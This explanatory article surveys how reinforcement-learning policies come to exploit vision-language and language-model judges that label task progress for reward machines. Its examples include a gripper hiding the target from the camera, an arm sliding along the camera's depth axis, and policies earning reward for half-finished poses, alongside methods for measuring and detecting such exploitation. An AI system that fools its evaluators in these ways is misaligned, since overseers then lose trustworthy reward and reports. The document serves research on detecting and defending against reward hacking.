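# How reinforcement-learning policies exploit vision-language and language-model judges that decide whether parts of a task are done

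## How a learned judge becomes part of a task specification

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward after each action. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase the total reward. Researchers use this method to train robots to handle objects and software agents to operate a phone.

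For a task with several steps, writing the rule that computes the reward is often the difficult part. Suppose a robot must open a drawer, put a cube into it and close the drawer again. The drawer is closed at both the start and the end, so the reward has to depend on what happened in between. One way to arrange this is an automaton, a small diagram of stages that advances each time the robot completes a step. Running the automaton requires checking, moment by moment, conditions such as whether the drawer is open. In a simulator, a line of code can look this up. Code can't look it up in a camera image, so researchers have begun to use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and outputs text or scores. Where the agent's work leaves a written record, a language model can do the same job. A model in this role is a judge, and its verdict serves as the truth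 value of a statement about the world or directly as a reward.

Judges make mistakes, and a policy can learn to cause them because training reinforces whatever behaviour brings a favourable verdict. If an automaton advances on a wrong verdict, the error also carries into every later step.

### Propositions, labels and reward machines

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ for each next state, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training seeks the policy that maximizes the expected value of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. "Markov" means that the current state and action suffice to determine the reward and the probability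 of each next state. If the state is a camera image, the drawer task breaks that condition, because closing the drawer should be rewarded only if the cube went in first, and the image doesn't show whether it did.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, restore the condition by adding a small memory. Their starting point is a set $P$ of propositions, statements about the world that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the drawer is open". A reward machine over $P$ is, in its simple form, a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$:

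- $U$ is a finite set of machine states, $u_0$ the one in which every episode starts, and $F$ a set of terminal states;
- $\delta_u : U \times 2^P \to U \cup F$ gives the next machine state;
- $\delta_r : U \times 2^P \to \mathbb{R}$ gives the reward.

The symbol $2^P$ stands for the set of all subsets of $P$, so the machine's input at each moment is the set of propositions that hold. A labelling function $L$ connects the machine to the environment by mapping what happened there to a set of propositions $\sigma$. The machine then moves from $u$ to $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$, and the agent receives the reward $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$. The policy $\pi(a \mid s,u)$ takes both the environment state $s$ and the machine state $u$ as input, and the reward is Markov again over these pairs.

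For the drawer task, let $P$ contain three propositions: *open*, *inside* (the cube is in the drawer) and *closed*. *Open* and *closed* are separate because a drawer left ajar may count as neither. The machine goes from $u_0$ to $u_1$ on *open*, from $u_1$ to $u_2$ on *inside*, and from $u_2$ to the terminal state $u_3$ on *closed*. It pays 0.2, 0.3 and 1 for the three transitions and nothing otherwise. A successful episode, labelled from a camera, runs like this:

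| Moment | What the robot does | Labels | Machine | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves its gripper to the handle | *closed* | stays in $u_0$ | 0 |
| 2 | pulls the drawer open | *open* | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0.2 |
| 3 | holds the cube above the drawer | *open* | stays in $u_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | lets the cube drop in | *open*, *inside* | $u_1 \to u_2$ | 0.3 |
| 5 | pushes the drawer shut | *closed* | $u_2 \to u_3$, end | 1 |

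At moment 1 the label *closed* is correct but earns no reward, because the machine has no transition for it in $u_0$. At moment 5 the cube is hidden from the camera, so *inside* is no longer among the labels. This does no harm, because $u_2$ already records that the cube is inside. If the last transition had required "*closed* and *inside*", the camera could never have shown that both were true.

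The sequence of labels must also preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and when the episode ends, a requirement that *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) states formally. If *inside* is removed from $P$, an episode with the cube and an episode without it produce the same sequence, *closed*, *open*, *closed*, so no automaton can distinguish them.

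Now suppose one verdict changes. At moment 3 the cube is above the open drawer, the camera is overhead, and the judge returns *inside*. This is a false positive, a verdict that a proposition holds when it does not. The machine moves to $u_2$ and gives a reward of 0.3. The robot can then put the cube on the table and push the drawer shut. The judge correctly returns *closed*, and the machine gives a reward of 1. The episode has earned the full 1.5 with the cube still outside the drawer, because the automaton guarantees only that the labels came in the prescribed order. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that the machine computes each state from the one before, so one wrong state makes the later ones wrong too.

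The opposite mistake, a false negative, is a verdict that a proposition does not hold when it does. It does less harm in this machine because it usually only delays a transition, while a single false positive is enough to trigger one wrongly. If the judge misses the open drawer in one image, the drawer is still open in the next, and the transition comes a moment late.

The ordering gives the policy fewer opportunities to exploit false labels. A false *inside* has no effect before the drawer opens, and neither does a false *closed* before the cube goes in. But the machine gets all its information from the labels, so the specification is only as reliable as its labelling function.

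### Where the labels come from

As Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) note in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, nearly all published work in this area gets its labels by running hand-written tests on a simulator's internal state. Such a test might compare the position of the drawer's joint with a threshold. These tests require access to the state and separate code for each proposition. They give wrong labels only when the code doesn't match the proposition's meaning, for instance when the threshold is so low that a drawer open just a crack counts as open. Outside a simulator, this kind of state is usually unavailable.

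A language model can write the tests instead. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) gives a written task description and a picture of the environment to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model (GPT-4o for most of the paper's tasks). This model drafts a reward machine, a second model returns corrections over several rounds, and the two then produce a Python function for each proposition. For a task in which the agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal square, the machine gives rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 1, the amounts borrowed for the drawer example above. The function for "has key" returns true when the agent is carrying an object of type "key". The functions read the simulator's state, so no judge is applied to images during training.

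Code of this kind reports the simulator's state exactly, so its errors come from testing the wrong thing. In one task, the function for "entered the goal room" returns true whenever the agent stands in the leftmost five columns of the grid, which is correct only on maps where the goal room is there. The door test in the key task accepts any open door on the map, which is harmless as long as there is only one door. Anyone who reads the code can find such shortcuts, but it is harder to tell how often they occur. Creus Castanyer and colleagues scored generated machines and code for 1,000 tasks and found that larger models got both right more often, but they used a language model to do the scoring.

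The automaton can also be faulty. In one task, the first draft had no transition for an agent that picks up the key and then drops it. A person pointed this out, and the revised machine returns to the earlier state and subtracts the 0.1 reward it had given. A similar edge in the drawer machine, from $u_2$ back to $u_1$ on "*open* and not *inside*" with a reward of −0.3, would cancel the false positive at moment 3 as soon as the judge returned a correct verdict, provided the drawer was still open. But a false negative could then undo real progress, so a machine with backward edges can recover from a single wrong verdict only if the judge also stays correct after a step is done.

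Ground-Compose-Reinforce needs no test code during training. A neural network learns the labelling function from recordings in which every moment is already correctly labelled. One of the two test environments, DrawerWorld, is close to the running example. A simulated robot arm faces two drawers and three boxes, and the propositions cover whether each drawer is open, whether the robot has lifted each box, and whether each box is in each drawer. Li and colleagues steered the arm by hand through 350 recordings and labelled them with a hand-written function, though human annotators could do this instead. Policy training then used only the network's labels. The algorithm repeatedly acts, labels the new state, advances the machine, gives the reward, and updates the policy.

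A classifier like this is most likely to fail in situations missing from its recordings, and a policy in training keeps reaching new ones. In DrawerWorld the labels worked fairly well. On a task that rewards every moment the robot holds up the red box, policies reached an average true return of 1,538, against 736 for the best recording. On a task where the robot must reveal and lift the green box, they averaged 0.61 out of 1, a shortfall that could come from the labels or from the learning. However, the classifier's task was easier than a camera-based judge's would be, because it received 78 numbers describing the positions of the objects and the gripper. Li and colleagues also name a problem that more recordings would not fix. A proposition can itself be ambiguous, and the policy may then satisfy a reading that nobody intended.

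Asking a VLM directly takes the least preparation because it requires only an image and a question. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) builds a labelling function this way, and ARM-FM could accept such queries in place of its Python functions. However, the conditions for a positive verdict are not written down, so nobody can tell in advance which images will get a wrong answer. The model may err when an object blocks the view, when two objects look alike, or when the scene differs from anything in its training data. A language model that judges a transcript has a further weakness, because the agent may have written part of that transcript.

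### How a verdict becomes an event

A reward machine accepts only propositions that are true or false, but many models produce other kinds of output. The most direct approach is to ask the model a yes-or-no question, because the machine can use the answer without conversion. The result then depends on how the question is worded. "Is the cube in the drawer?" and "Has the robot released the cube inside the drawer?" should get different answers at moment 3.

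A model may instead return a probability, and the designer picks a threshold above which the proposition counts as true. Li and colleagues (2024) illustrate the danger with a mining robot that cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. For one cell that holds pyrite, its model gives gold a probability of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, digging there produces the event "got gold", and the machine sends the robot to the depot with worthless rock. The threshold discards the 0.4 probability that the cell holds no gold. One remedy is to pass the uncertainty on as a belief over machine states, which assigns a probability to each state the machine might be in.

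Image-text similarity takes more steps. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, use CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into vectors and places matching pairs close together. If $f(o)$ is the vector for the image and $g(l)$ the vector for the goal sentence, they compute

$$p(o,l) = \frac{\exp(f(o)\cdot g(l)/\tau)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(f(o)\cdot g(l')/\tau)}$$

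where the sum runs over the goal and a fixed set of alternative sentences, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the result favours the best match. The reward is 1 if $p$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$, and the episode then ends. The score is a comparison: it gives the goal sentence's share of the match among the sentences on the list. If the list contains "a cube in a drawer" and "a cube on a table" but nothing about a cube in mid-air, an image of the cube above the drawer still has to divide its probability between the two. Wording matters here too. In tests on a simulated Android phone, descriptions of the finished screen worked better than commands that began with "open".

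Some designers skip the threshold and use the similarity itself as the reward at every step. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tried this with CLIP on three of their grid tasks, and the agent made no progress on any. They suspect that CLIP handles abstract pictures and spatial relations poorly. A judge can thus fail by giving the policy nothing to learn from or exploit.

A progress score estimates how close the agent is to making a proposition true. Ground-Compose-Reinforce learns one score for each proposition and one for its negation, then combines them by taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". The agent receives a bonus proportional to the change in the score, but only labels advance the machine. Without such bonuses, the robot learned none of the three DrawerWorld tasks. Errors in the score mostly misdirect exploration. The minimum, for example, is too optimistic: a half-open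 drawer is close to both *open* and *closed*, so "*open* and *closed*" receives a high score although it can never be true. A VLM can also supply the scores, as it does for Parac and Ardon. A designer who put a threshold on a progress score would turn it back into a label that can advance the machine.

### Judge error and exploitation

Suppose the judge returns *inside* for nearly every image of a cube held above the drawer. This is judge error, which anyone can measure on recordings without training a policy. Exploitation is a change in the policy, caused by training on the judge's verdicts, that makes false positives more frequent. Here the robot would learn to hold the cube above the drawer, collect the 0.3 reward, and then shut the drawer. The judge would be unchanged, but it would make this error far more often. The automaton carries a false *inside* forward whether the robot reached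 that position by accident or because of training.

Telling error from exploitation requires ground truth, the actual outcome as measured independently of the judge, for example from simulator state. Write $L^*$ for the true labels and $\hat L$ for the judge's. The false positive rate for a proposition $q$ under policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{FPR}_\pi(q) = \Pr_{s \sim \pi}\big[\, q \in \hat L(s) \mid q \notin L^*(s) \,\big],$$

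the share of truly negative cases, among the states that the policy visits, in which the judge returns $q$. The subscript matters, because the same judge can have a low rate on one policy's behaviour and a high rate on another's. A study therefore has to measure the rate before and after training. Even a rise leaves one innocent explanation. Imagine that the rate for *inside* climbs from 2% to 30%. Any competent robot holds the cube above the drawer on its way to dropping it in, and an untrained one almost never does. If a control policy, trained on the true reward, reaches 28%, the rise comes from competence. If the control stays at 5%, the judge's reward is the likely cause.

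The incentive to exploit a judge also depends on whether its verdicts determine the reward. In the 2024 experiments of Li and colleagues, the agent receives the true reward during training, and the uncertain labels are used only to estimate the machine state. A false positive can confuse the policy, but it adds no reward, so training does not encourage the policy to produce one. In Ground-Compose-Reinforce, the learned labels determine the reward, so training can reinforce behavior that produces false positives.

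Low true performance alone does not show that a policy is exploiting its judge. In robot-arm tasks for which ARM-FM wrote the reward machines, the arm learned to grasp an object and then leave it where it was. Every label was correct, but the machine gave too much reward for the grasp, and a person fixed this by rescaling the reward amounts.

Ground-Compose-Reinforce includes a comparison in which a single network predicted the reward for a whole task from the history of observations, with no separate propositions. In DrawerWorld, policies trained on this network earned a high return according to its predictions and none according to the true labels. This result is consistent with exploitation, but also with a network that predicts reward for almost any movement. Only the predicted return of an untrained policy can distinguish the two. The comparisons include no policy trained on the true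 reward, but the version with separate propositions succeeded using the same recordings, so the tasks were possible.

Baumli and colleagues logged the true reward throughout training, while their agent received only CLIP's verdicts. They found a steady gap between the two, as expected from an imperfect judge, but no reward hacking within their training budget. They define reward hacking as the true reward falling while the judged reward keeps rising. This criterion is demanding, because the true reward can still rise when a policy gets better at both the task and causing false positives. Their setup also corresponds to a reward machine with a single transition, since the first positive verdict ends the episode. A false positive therefore yields only one undeserved reward. In the drawer task, a false *inside* also lets the policy go on to earn the largest reward, for closing the drawer. An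 experiment with one judged goal cannot measure how much this adds to the incentive to cause false positives.

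## Tests of judges on recorded behaviour

Researchers measure a judge's error by collecting recordings of robots attempting tasks, having people or a simulator label which attempts succeeded, and comparing the judge's verdicts with those labels. Because the recordings stay fixed, anyone can run the same test on different judges and compare the results. The recordings do not come from policies that have adapted to the judge, so the test cannot detect exploitation directly.

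When verdicts are yes or no, the comparison yields four counts, known as a confusion matrix: successes accepted, successes rejected, failures accepted and failures rejected. The true positive rate is the share of successes that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of failures it accepts. Accuracy combines the two rates in a way that depends on the mix of recordings. If 90% of the recordings show a success, a judge that always answers yes scores 90%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so the same judge scores 50%. *OSReward* (2026), a test of 27 VLMs on recordings of agents operating computers, reports both shares and their mean. The separate shares matter more than the mean for a reward machine, because false positives usually do more harm than false negatives.

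### Success detection as question answering

*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) treated judging as answering questions about video. People marked when each recorded task succeeded. The researchers cut the recordings into clips of eight frames, one per second, and paired each clip with a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert the medium gear?" The correct answer was yes if the clip ended with the task done. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, to give these answers. Without fine-tuning, the model did little better than chance.

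They judged a whole episode by combining the answers for its clips. In a simulated household, an episode passed if the judge accepted any one of its clips. This rule works like a reward machine with a single transition, and one wrongly accepted clip is enough to pass a failed episode. If a judge wrongly accepted 2% of clips, independently, it would pass 18% of failed episodes that were ten clips long.

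Flamingo reached a balanced accuracy of 83% on new household episodes and 85% on episodes by new agents, close to the roughly 88% estimated for human raters from how often they disagree. On tasks absent from its training data, its accuracy fell to 59%. The result for new agents is encouraging because a policy in training is also a new agent. But Du and colleagues do not describe training those agents on Flamingo's judgments, so the agents would not have learned to exploit its mistakes.

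The second set of recordings showed a real robot arm inserting and removing gears. The test compared Flamingo with image classifiers built separately for each of the six tasks. From the usual camera, the classifiers scored 97% to 99%, while Flamingo scored 94% to 96% on insertion and 82% to 87% on removal. From a camera behind the basket, three of the classifiers dropped to between 51% and 54%, while Flamingo lost at most 7.8 points. Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, fine-tuned a different VLM, MiniGPT-4, and found it robust to rewording but less so to visual changes, so not every VLM judge tolerates a new view. A policy usually cannot move the camera, but it can create an unfamiliar view by putting its gripper between the camera and the drawer.

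Du and colleagues also trained policies to copy the demonstrations that a judge had accepted. On inserting the large gear, the policy that relied on Flamingo succeeded in 30% of 100 episodes and the one that relied on the classifier in 33%, although the judges' accuracies were 95% and 99%. A judge's mistakes do less harm in copying than in reinforcement learning. A wrongly accepted recording adds one bad example, whereas a policy trained by reinforcement learning tries new behaviour and keeps whatever the judge accepts. Du and colleagues wrote that such a judge's false positives and false negatives needed thorough study before anyone used it as a reward.

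### How RoboReward makes its failures

Counting false positives requires recordings of failures, and robot datasets contain few, because people mostly record demonstrations for robots to copy. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) therefore made failures out of successes. One method keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and none if it was to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini, a VLM from OpenAI, describes the video and plans a series of such instructions, a small language model writes them, and GPT-5 mini checks the result. The other method cuts the video short and leaves the instruction unchanged. In the drawer task, the shortened video could end with the cube still in the air.

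Each example has a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). An example that misses a single minor requirement gets a 4, and the rubric says that releasing the gripper at the end can be a minor requirement. A designer who converts the scores to true/false labels and counts 4 as true could therefore accept an example in which the robot is still holding a cube inside the drawer.

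Lee and colleagues added recordings from RoboArena, where people had run robot policies on real tasks and scored the outcomes, including genuine failures. After a person had checked every test example, 2,831 remained, including 1,000 from RoboArena. The researchers had 22 VLMs score each example and computed the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the correct one. Their own fine-tuned model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest error, at 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691 and GPT-5 at 0.811. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, came eleventh at 0.906. The weakest model's error was 1.607. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Errors also varied widely between datasets. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.395 on one robot dataset and 1.491 on another, so a designer would have to test a judge on the robot and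 camera in question.

GPT-5 mini's second place warrants some caution, because the same model planned and checked the manufactured examples. The human annotators also saw its reasoning next to each score they were asked to confirm. On RoboArena, where people set the scores, GPT-5 mini ranked fifth.

It is also uncertain how closely the manufactured failures resemble those that robots produce. When Lee and colleagues left them out of the training data, their smaller model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 on the full benchmark but fell slightly on RoboArena, from 0.806 to 0.797. They conclude that RoboArena, which uses a single robot platform, is too narrow to train a general judge. But the results would look the same if manufactured failures mainly taught a model to recognize other manufactured failures.

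A mean absolute error treats a score that is two points too high like one that is two points too low. It can also hide a high rate of one particular mistake, such as accepting the right action on the wrong object, whereas Parac and Ardon report accuracy for each proposition. Lee and colleagues do describe three errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on real robot runs:

- The task was to pull a drawer out. The gripper slumped to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave 5 out of 5.
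- On the same task, the robot opened the drawer and the model gave 2 out of 5.
- The task was to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel. The last frame showed the monkey held above the towel, and the model gave 5 out of 5.

In a reward machine, the first score would become a false *open*. The third repeats the error from the drawer example with a towel. When the researchers asked the model to describe the first video, its description included the fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box. They suggest that the model fills in the usual course of an action from partial evidence. If that is right, a policy might earn the reward by making only the approach, but three selected cases cannot show how often this would work.

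### Asking for a more confident yes

A designer can reduce false positives without changing the model by demanding more confidence. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, tried this with a judge that selects training data. Their robot policy practises partly inside a video model that generates imagined attempts, a VLM picks out the successful ones, and the policy learns to copy them. To check the VLM, they labelled 40 recorded attempts by hand. When they simply asked for a yes or no, the verdicts were as follows:

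| Human label | Judge answers yes | Judge answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 |

The judge accepted 68% of the successes and 44% of the failures, and 15 of its 23 positive verdicts were right. The sample had only 18 failures, so a 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is wide, from about 25% to 66%.

Guo and colleagues then replaced the model's answer with the probability it assigned to the word "yes", accepting an attempt only if this exceeded 0.8. They report substantially fewer false positives. However, if the model's plain answer is yes whenever the probability exceeds one half, a cutoff of 0.8 can only remove acceptances. It would still miss the seven successes that the plain question missed, and it may also miss some of the other 15.

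In VLAW a missed success matters little, because the video model generates 500 attempts per task in each round and the policy can learn from the rest. It matters more for a reward machine that has to track one particular episode. If the camera angle keeps the probability below 0.8 in every frame that shows the cube in the drawer, the machine never leaves $u_1$, and the robot gets no reward for work it has done.

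### When the proposition is rarely true

More than half of the attempts in that sample were successes. During an episode, a labelling function receives a very different mix, because a given proposition may be false in nearly every frame. Suppose that a subgoal holds in 1% of frames and that the judge has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. Out of 10,000 frames, the subgoal holds in 100, and the judge reports it in 95 of them. It also reports the subgoal in 198 of the 9,900 frames where it does not hold. The probability that a positive verdict is right is

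$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.99} = \frac{95}{293} \approx 0.32.$$

About two in three positive verdicts are wrong, although the judge's balanced accuracy is 96.5%, higher than anything Du and colleagues measured for Flamingo on the gear tasks. For nine in ten positive verdicts to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Even if a judge makes no false positives, researchers need to test it on about 3,000 independent failures to be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. With 18 failures, a perfect result would only show that the rate is below about 15%.

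The mix also matters when researchers choose which recordings to label. For *CUA-Universe* (2026), a training environment for software agents, people checked 30 accepted and 30 rejected runs for each of 16 applications. Equal numbers make rare errors easier to find, but they misrepresent how often the judge accepts a run, so the researchers had to reweight the counts. *CUA-Universe* reports a false negative rate of 5.2%, which is the share of rejected runs that were full successes (25 of 480). The term usually means the share of successes that the judge rejects, which can be a very different number. None of the 480 accepted runs was a complete failure, but some could have been only partly done. For a reward machine, the missing part might be the proposition the judge was meant to check.

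Training also changes the share of frames in which the subgoal holds. If the policy improves until that share is 20%, the same judge is right in 92% of its positive verdicts. If the policy has also learned to fool the judge, raising the false positive rate from 2% to 10%, positive verdicts are right 70% of the time, which is still far better than the original 32%. A researcher who tracked only the share of positive verdicts that are right would miss the exploitation, so the false positive rate has to be measured among the truly negative cases.

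### Does accuracy on recordings predict the result of training?

Lee and colleagues saved a VLM judge at several stages of fine-tuning, measured each version's error on held-out recordings, and used each version as the reward for training policies on three simulated robot-arm tasks. More accurate versions tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). In a separate comparison, judges that scored progress trained policies almost as well as the simulator's own reward did, while a judge that returned only success or failure did clearly worse. This is a disadvantage for reward machines, which need a true-or-false label for every proposition.

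They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with a reward at the end of each episode. The table gives the success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The order matches the benchmark, but the samples are small. The rise from 5% to 10% is one more success in 20 trials. The success rates also don't show whether the policies exploited the learned judges or only learned less from noisy rewards.

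A result from Fluri and colleagues (2025) appears to contradict the correlation. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, they prove that low error on the training data does not guarantee low regret after optimization. Regret is the true reward that the trained policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Suppose that in one recording out of a thousand the robot leans its gripper against the closed drawer. If the judge always mistakes this for an open drawer but makes no other errors, its error on the recordings is 0.1%. A policy that leans on the drawer in every episode would get full reward from the judge but never open the drawer. If leaning were ten times rarer in the recordings, the measured error would be ten times smaller, but the regret would be just as large.

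The two findings are compatible because training changes the behaviour that the judge assesses. An average over recordings weights each situation by how often it occurs in them. Training makes situations that earn reward more common, including ones that are rare in the recordings. The theorem concerns possible outcomes, while the correlation was observed with one family of judges on three tasks.

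The training method may also have strengthened the correlation. Lee and colleagues used an algorithm that leaves a pretrained policy unchanged and adjusts only the random noise from which it generates movements. This largely limits the robot to movements the pretrained policy could already produce, so the recordings are more likely to contain similar ones. An algorithm that changes the policy could lead to movements less like those recorded. The judges also ranged from a model with no fine-tuning to one with a great deal, so the correlation is little help in choosing between two good judges.

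A judge's error can change even when no policy is trained against it. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) cite a judge whose accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recorded and generated video of the same tasks. They also note that statistical guarantees based on a fixed set of recordings no longer hold once training changes the behaviour. A cutoff like VLAW's 0.8 has the same problem if a designer chooses it using old recordings and then trains a policy to score above it.

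### Scoring a policy with judges it never met

Wan and colleagues propose a direct test of exploitability that does not require ground truth. The researcher scores the first and last versions of a policy twice, once with the judge that supplied the reward and once with a panel of judges that had no part in the training. If $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ is the improvement according to the training judge and $\Delta_{\text{panel}}$ the improvement according to the panel, the measure is

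$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}.$$

Suppose the training judge accepts 20% of episodes at the start and 80% at the end, while the panel's acceptance rate rises from 20% to 35%. The ratio is 15/60, or 0.25, so the panel confirms a quarter of the improvement. A ratio of 1 would mean that the panel confirmed all of it, and a negative ratio would mean that the panel's scores fell while the reward rose. Wan and colleagues ask for both differences to be reported with the ratio, because the ratio becomes unstable when $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ is small. For every saved stage of training, they also suggest giving the panel the episodes that the training judge accepted and reporting how many the panel rejects.

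The test depends on the panel making different mistakes from the training judge. If every judge on the panel mistook a monkey held above a towel for one lying on it, a policy could exploit that mistake and still get a ratio of 1. Judges that miss many real successes cause the opposite error, because they confirm too little of a real improvement. In a simulator, researchers can avoid both problems by measuring the true outcome, as Baumli and colleagues did. On a real robot, people could label a sample of episodes from the beginning and end of training, which Wan and colleagues also recommend for measuring how much the judge's error has grown.

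Researchers have made this kind of comparison for language models, and according to the survey, training on a weak judge produced gains that an independent panel did not confirm. The discrepancy grew as training continued. Wan and colleagues found no such test for learned judges of robot behaviour in the literature up to early July 2026, although they note that the necessary simulators and training code are public.

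## Simulated robots trained against a visual judge

Researchers have trained simulated robots on a judge's reward and checked the true outcome separately to see whether the two differ. Most of these runs have a single judged goal, such as moving a gripper to a target or putting a nut on a peg. Researchers can use them to learn how a policy comes to cause false positives, but not how an automaton then responds to them.

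### What one camera leaves out

The first well-known case involved human judges. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on a reward learned from people's judgments of short video clips. A gripper that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so it only looked to the raters as if it were grasping the object.

Geometry explains why this works. Put the origin at the camera and let $z$ be the distance along its viewing axis. A simple camera maps a point $(x,y,z)$ to the image position

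$$(u,v) = \left(\frac{f x}{z}, \frac{f y}{z}\right),$$

where $f$ is the focal length. Multiplying $x$, $y$ and $z$ by the same positive number changes nothing, so every point on a ray from the camera lands on the same spot in the image. If the target is 1.5 metres from the camera and the gripper is on the same ray at 1.3 metres, the gripper covers the target although 20 centimetres separate them.

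Two clues to depth remain. The nearer object hides the farther one, which shows their order but not the distance between them. The gripper also looks about 15% larger than it would at the target's distance, but a judge can use this only if it has the expected size for comparison. This difference shrinks as the gripper approaches the target. At 4 centimetres it is under 3%, so images of the gripper touching and almost touching the target look nearly the same.

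A 2025 student project for a reinforcement learning course at Stanford tested whether a VLM judge has the same weakness. The task was FetchReach, where a simulated arm must move its gripper to a red target. The judge was Gemma-3, a VLM with 27 billion parameters, which received an image after every action and returned a number as the reward. The students had already solved the task with the simulator's own reward. They used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous movements, with hindsight experience replay, which learns from a failed attempt by treating the place the arm reached as the goal.

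Before training on the judge, they measured the correlation between its reward and the gripper's true closeness to the target. The correlation was 0.6 when the gripper and target were in a plane parallel to the image, −0.2 when they were on a line running away from the camera, and 0.1 when they were at random positions. The reward therefore reflected horizontal and vertical position but not depth.

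They then trained a policy on this reward and ran it on 100 random targets. More than 80% of the final gripper positions were in a narrow corridor running from the camera through the target. The sideways and forward errors had a correlation of 0.90, as expected if the arm slid along the axis of a camera looking across the table at 45 degrees. The gripper finished within 0.05 units of the target, the threshold for success, in only 7% of episodes.

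The arm finished in the corridor 80% of the time but at the target only 7% of the time. That combination suggests exploitation, whereas the corridor figure alone would prove little, because a perfect policy would also finish in the corridor, at the target. Some of the misses were probably ordinary inaccuracy, since final positions within the corridor had a standard deviation of 0.08 units, which is more than the success threshold. The policy also need not have sought out the wrong depth. If a judge gives no useful reward for correcting depth, training will correct the other two directions and leave depth uncorrected. That still counts as exploitation if false positives became more frequent than before training, but the students give no figures for the untrained arm. They also describe the judge's reward as high without reporting it, and they give the success rate as 7% in one place and 0%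 in another.

To counter this, they added a second viewpoint. The judge saw the scene from the side in half of the parallel simulations and from the front in the other half. A depth error of $d$ in one view appears as a sideways error of $d \sin\theta$ in a second view whose axis is at an angle $\theta$ to the first. At 90 degrees the whole error is visible, but at 10 degrees only 17% of it is. As long as the policy has no information about which camera the judge is using, it has to do well on the average of the two rewards, and only the target position looks right in both views. Success rose from 7% to 41%, and 95% of episodes ended within 0.12 units of the target.

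The students wrote that the remedy was specific to their environment and would probably fail in many others. They tested one task and made few runs, because each took more than 30 hours. Their course report was not peer-reviewed, and its main value is that the failure in training matches both the geometry and the measurements made beforehand. Consistent with this, the same judge trained policies to 100% success on a small grid maze and 93% on a taxi game, where depth plays no part.

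Adding a second camera would not be enough by itself in the drawer task from the beginning. In an overhead image, a cube above the drawer looks like a cube inside it, because the camera points straight down and the image doesn't clearly show height. A side camera shows the gap between the cube and the drawer, but the front of the drawer hides the cube once it has dropped in. If each episode used one of the two cameras at random, the judge would miss real successes in the side-camera episodes. The judge would need both images at once, and a question that specifies what to look for in each.

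### Poses that a human grader rejected

In FetchReach, the image left out the distance that mattered. A judge may also fail when the image contains everything but the difference between success and failure is small. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to take up eight poses. The reward at every step was the CLIP similarity between the image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They trained it with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, for 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps.

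No code could measure the true outcome, so one of the researchers graded 100 episodes per pose. An episode passed if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time. Kneeling, the lotus position, standing, raised arms and the splits scored 100%. Hands on hips scored 64%, and crossed arms and standing on one leg scored 0%.

Training failed to produce crossed arms or hands on hips, but Rocamonde and colleagues give no reward figures for the rejected poses, so their results don't establish whether the humanoid exploited the judge by collecting high reward for half a pose. The grading rules suggest what such half-poses might look like: hands that touched without crossing did not count as crossed arms, and hands on the chest did not count as hands on hips. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish either pose from plain standing. They think the simulated body may be unable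 to stand on one leg because its feet are round.

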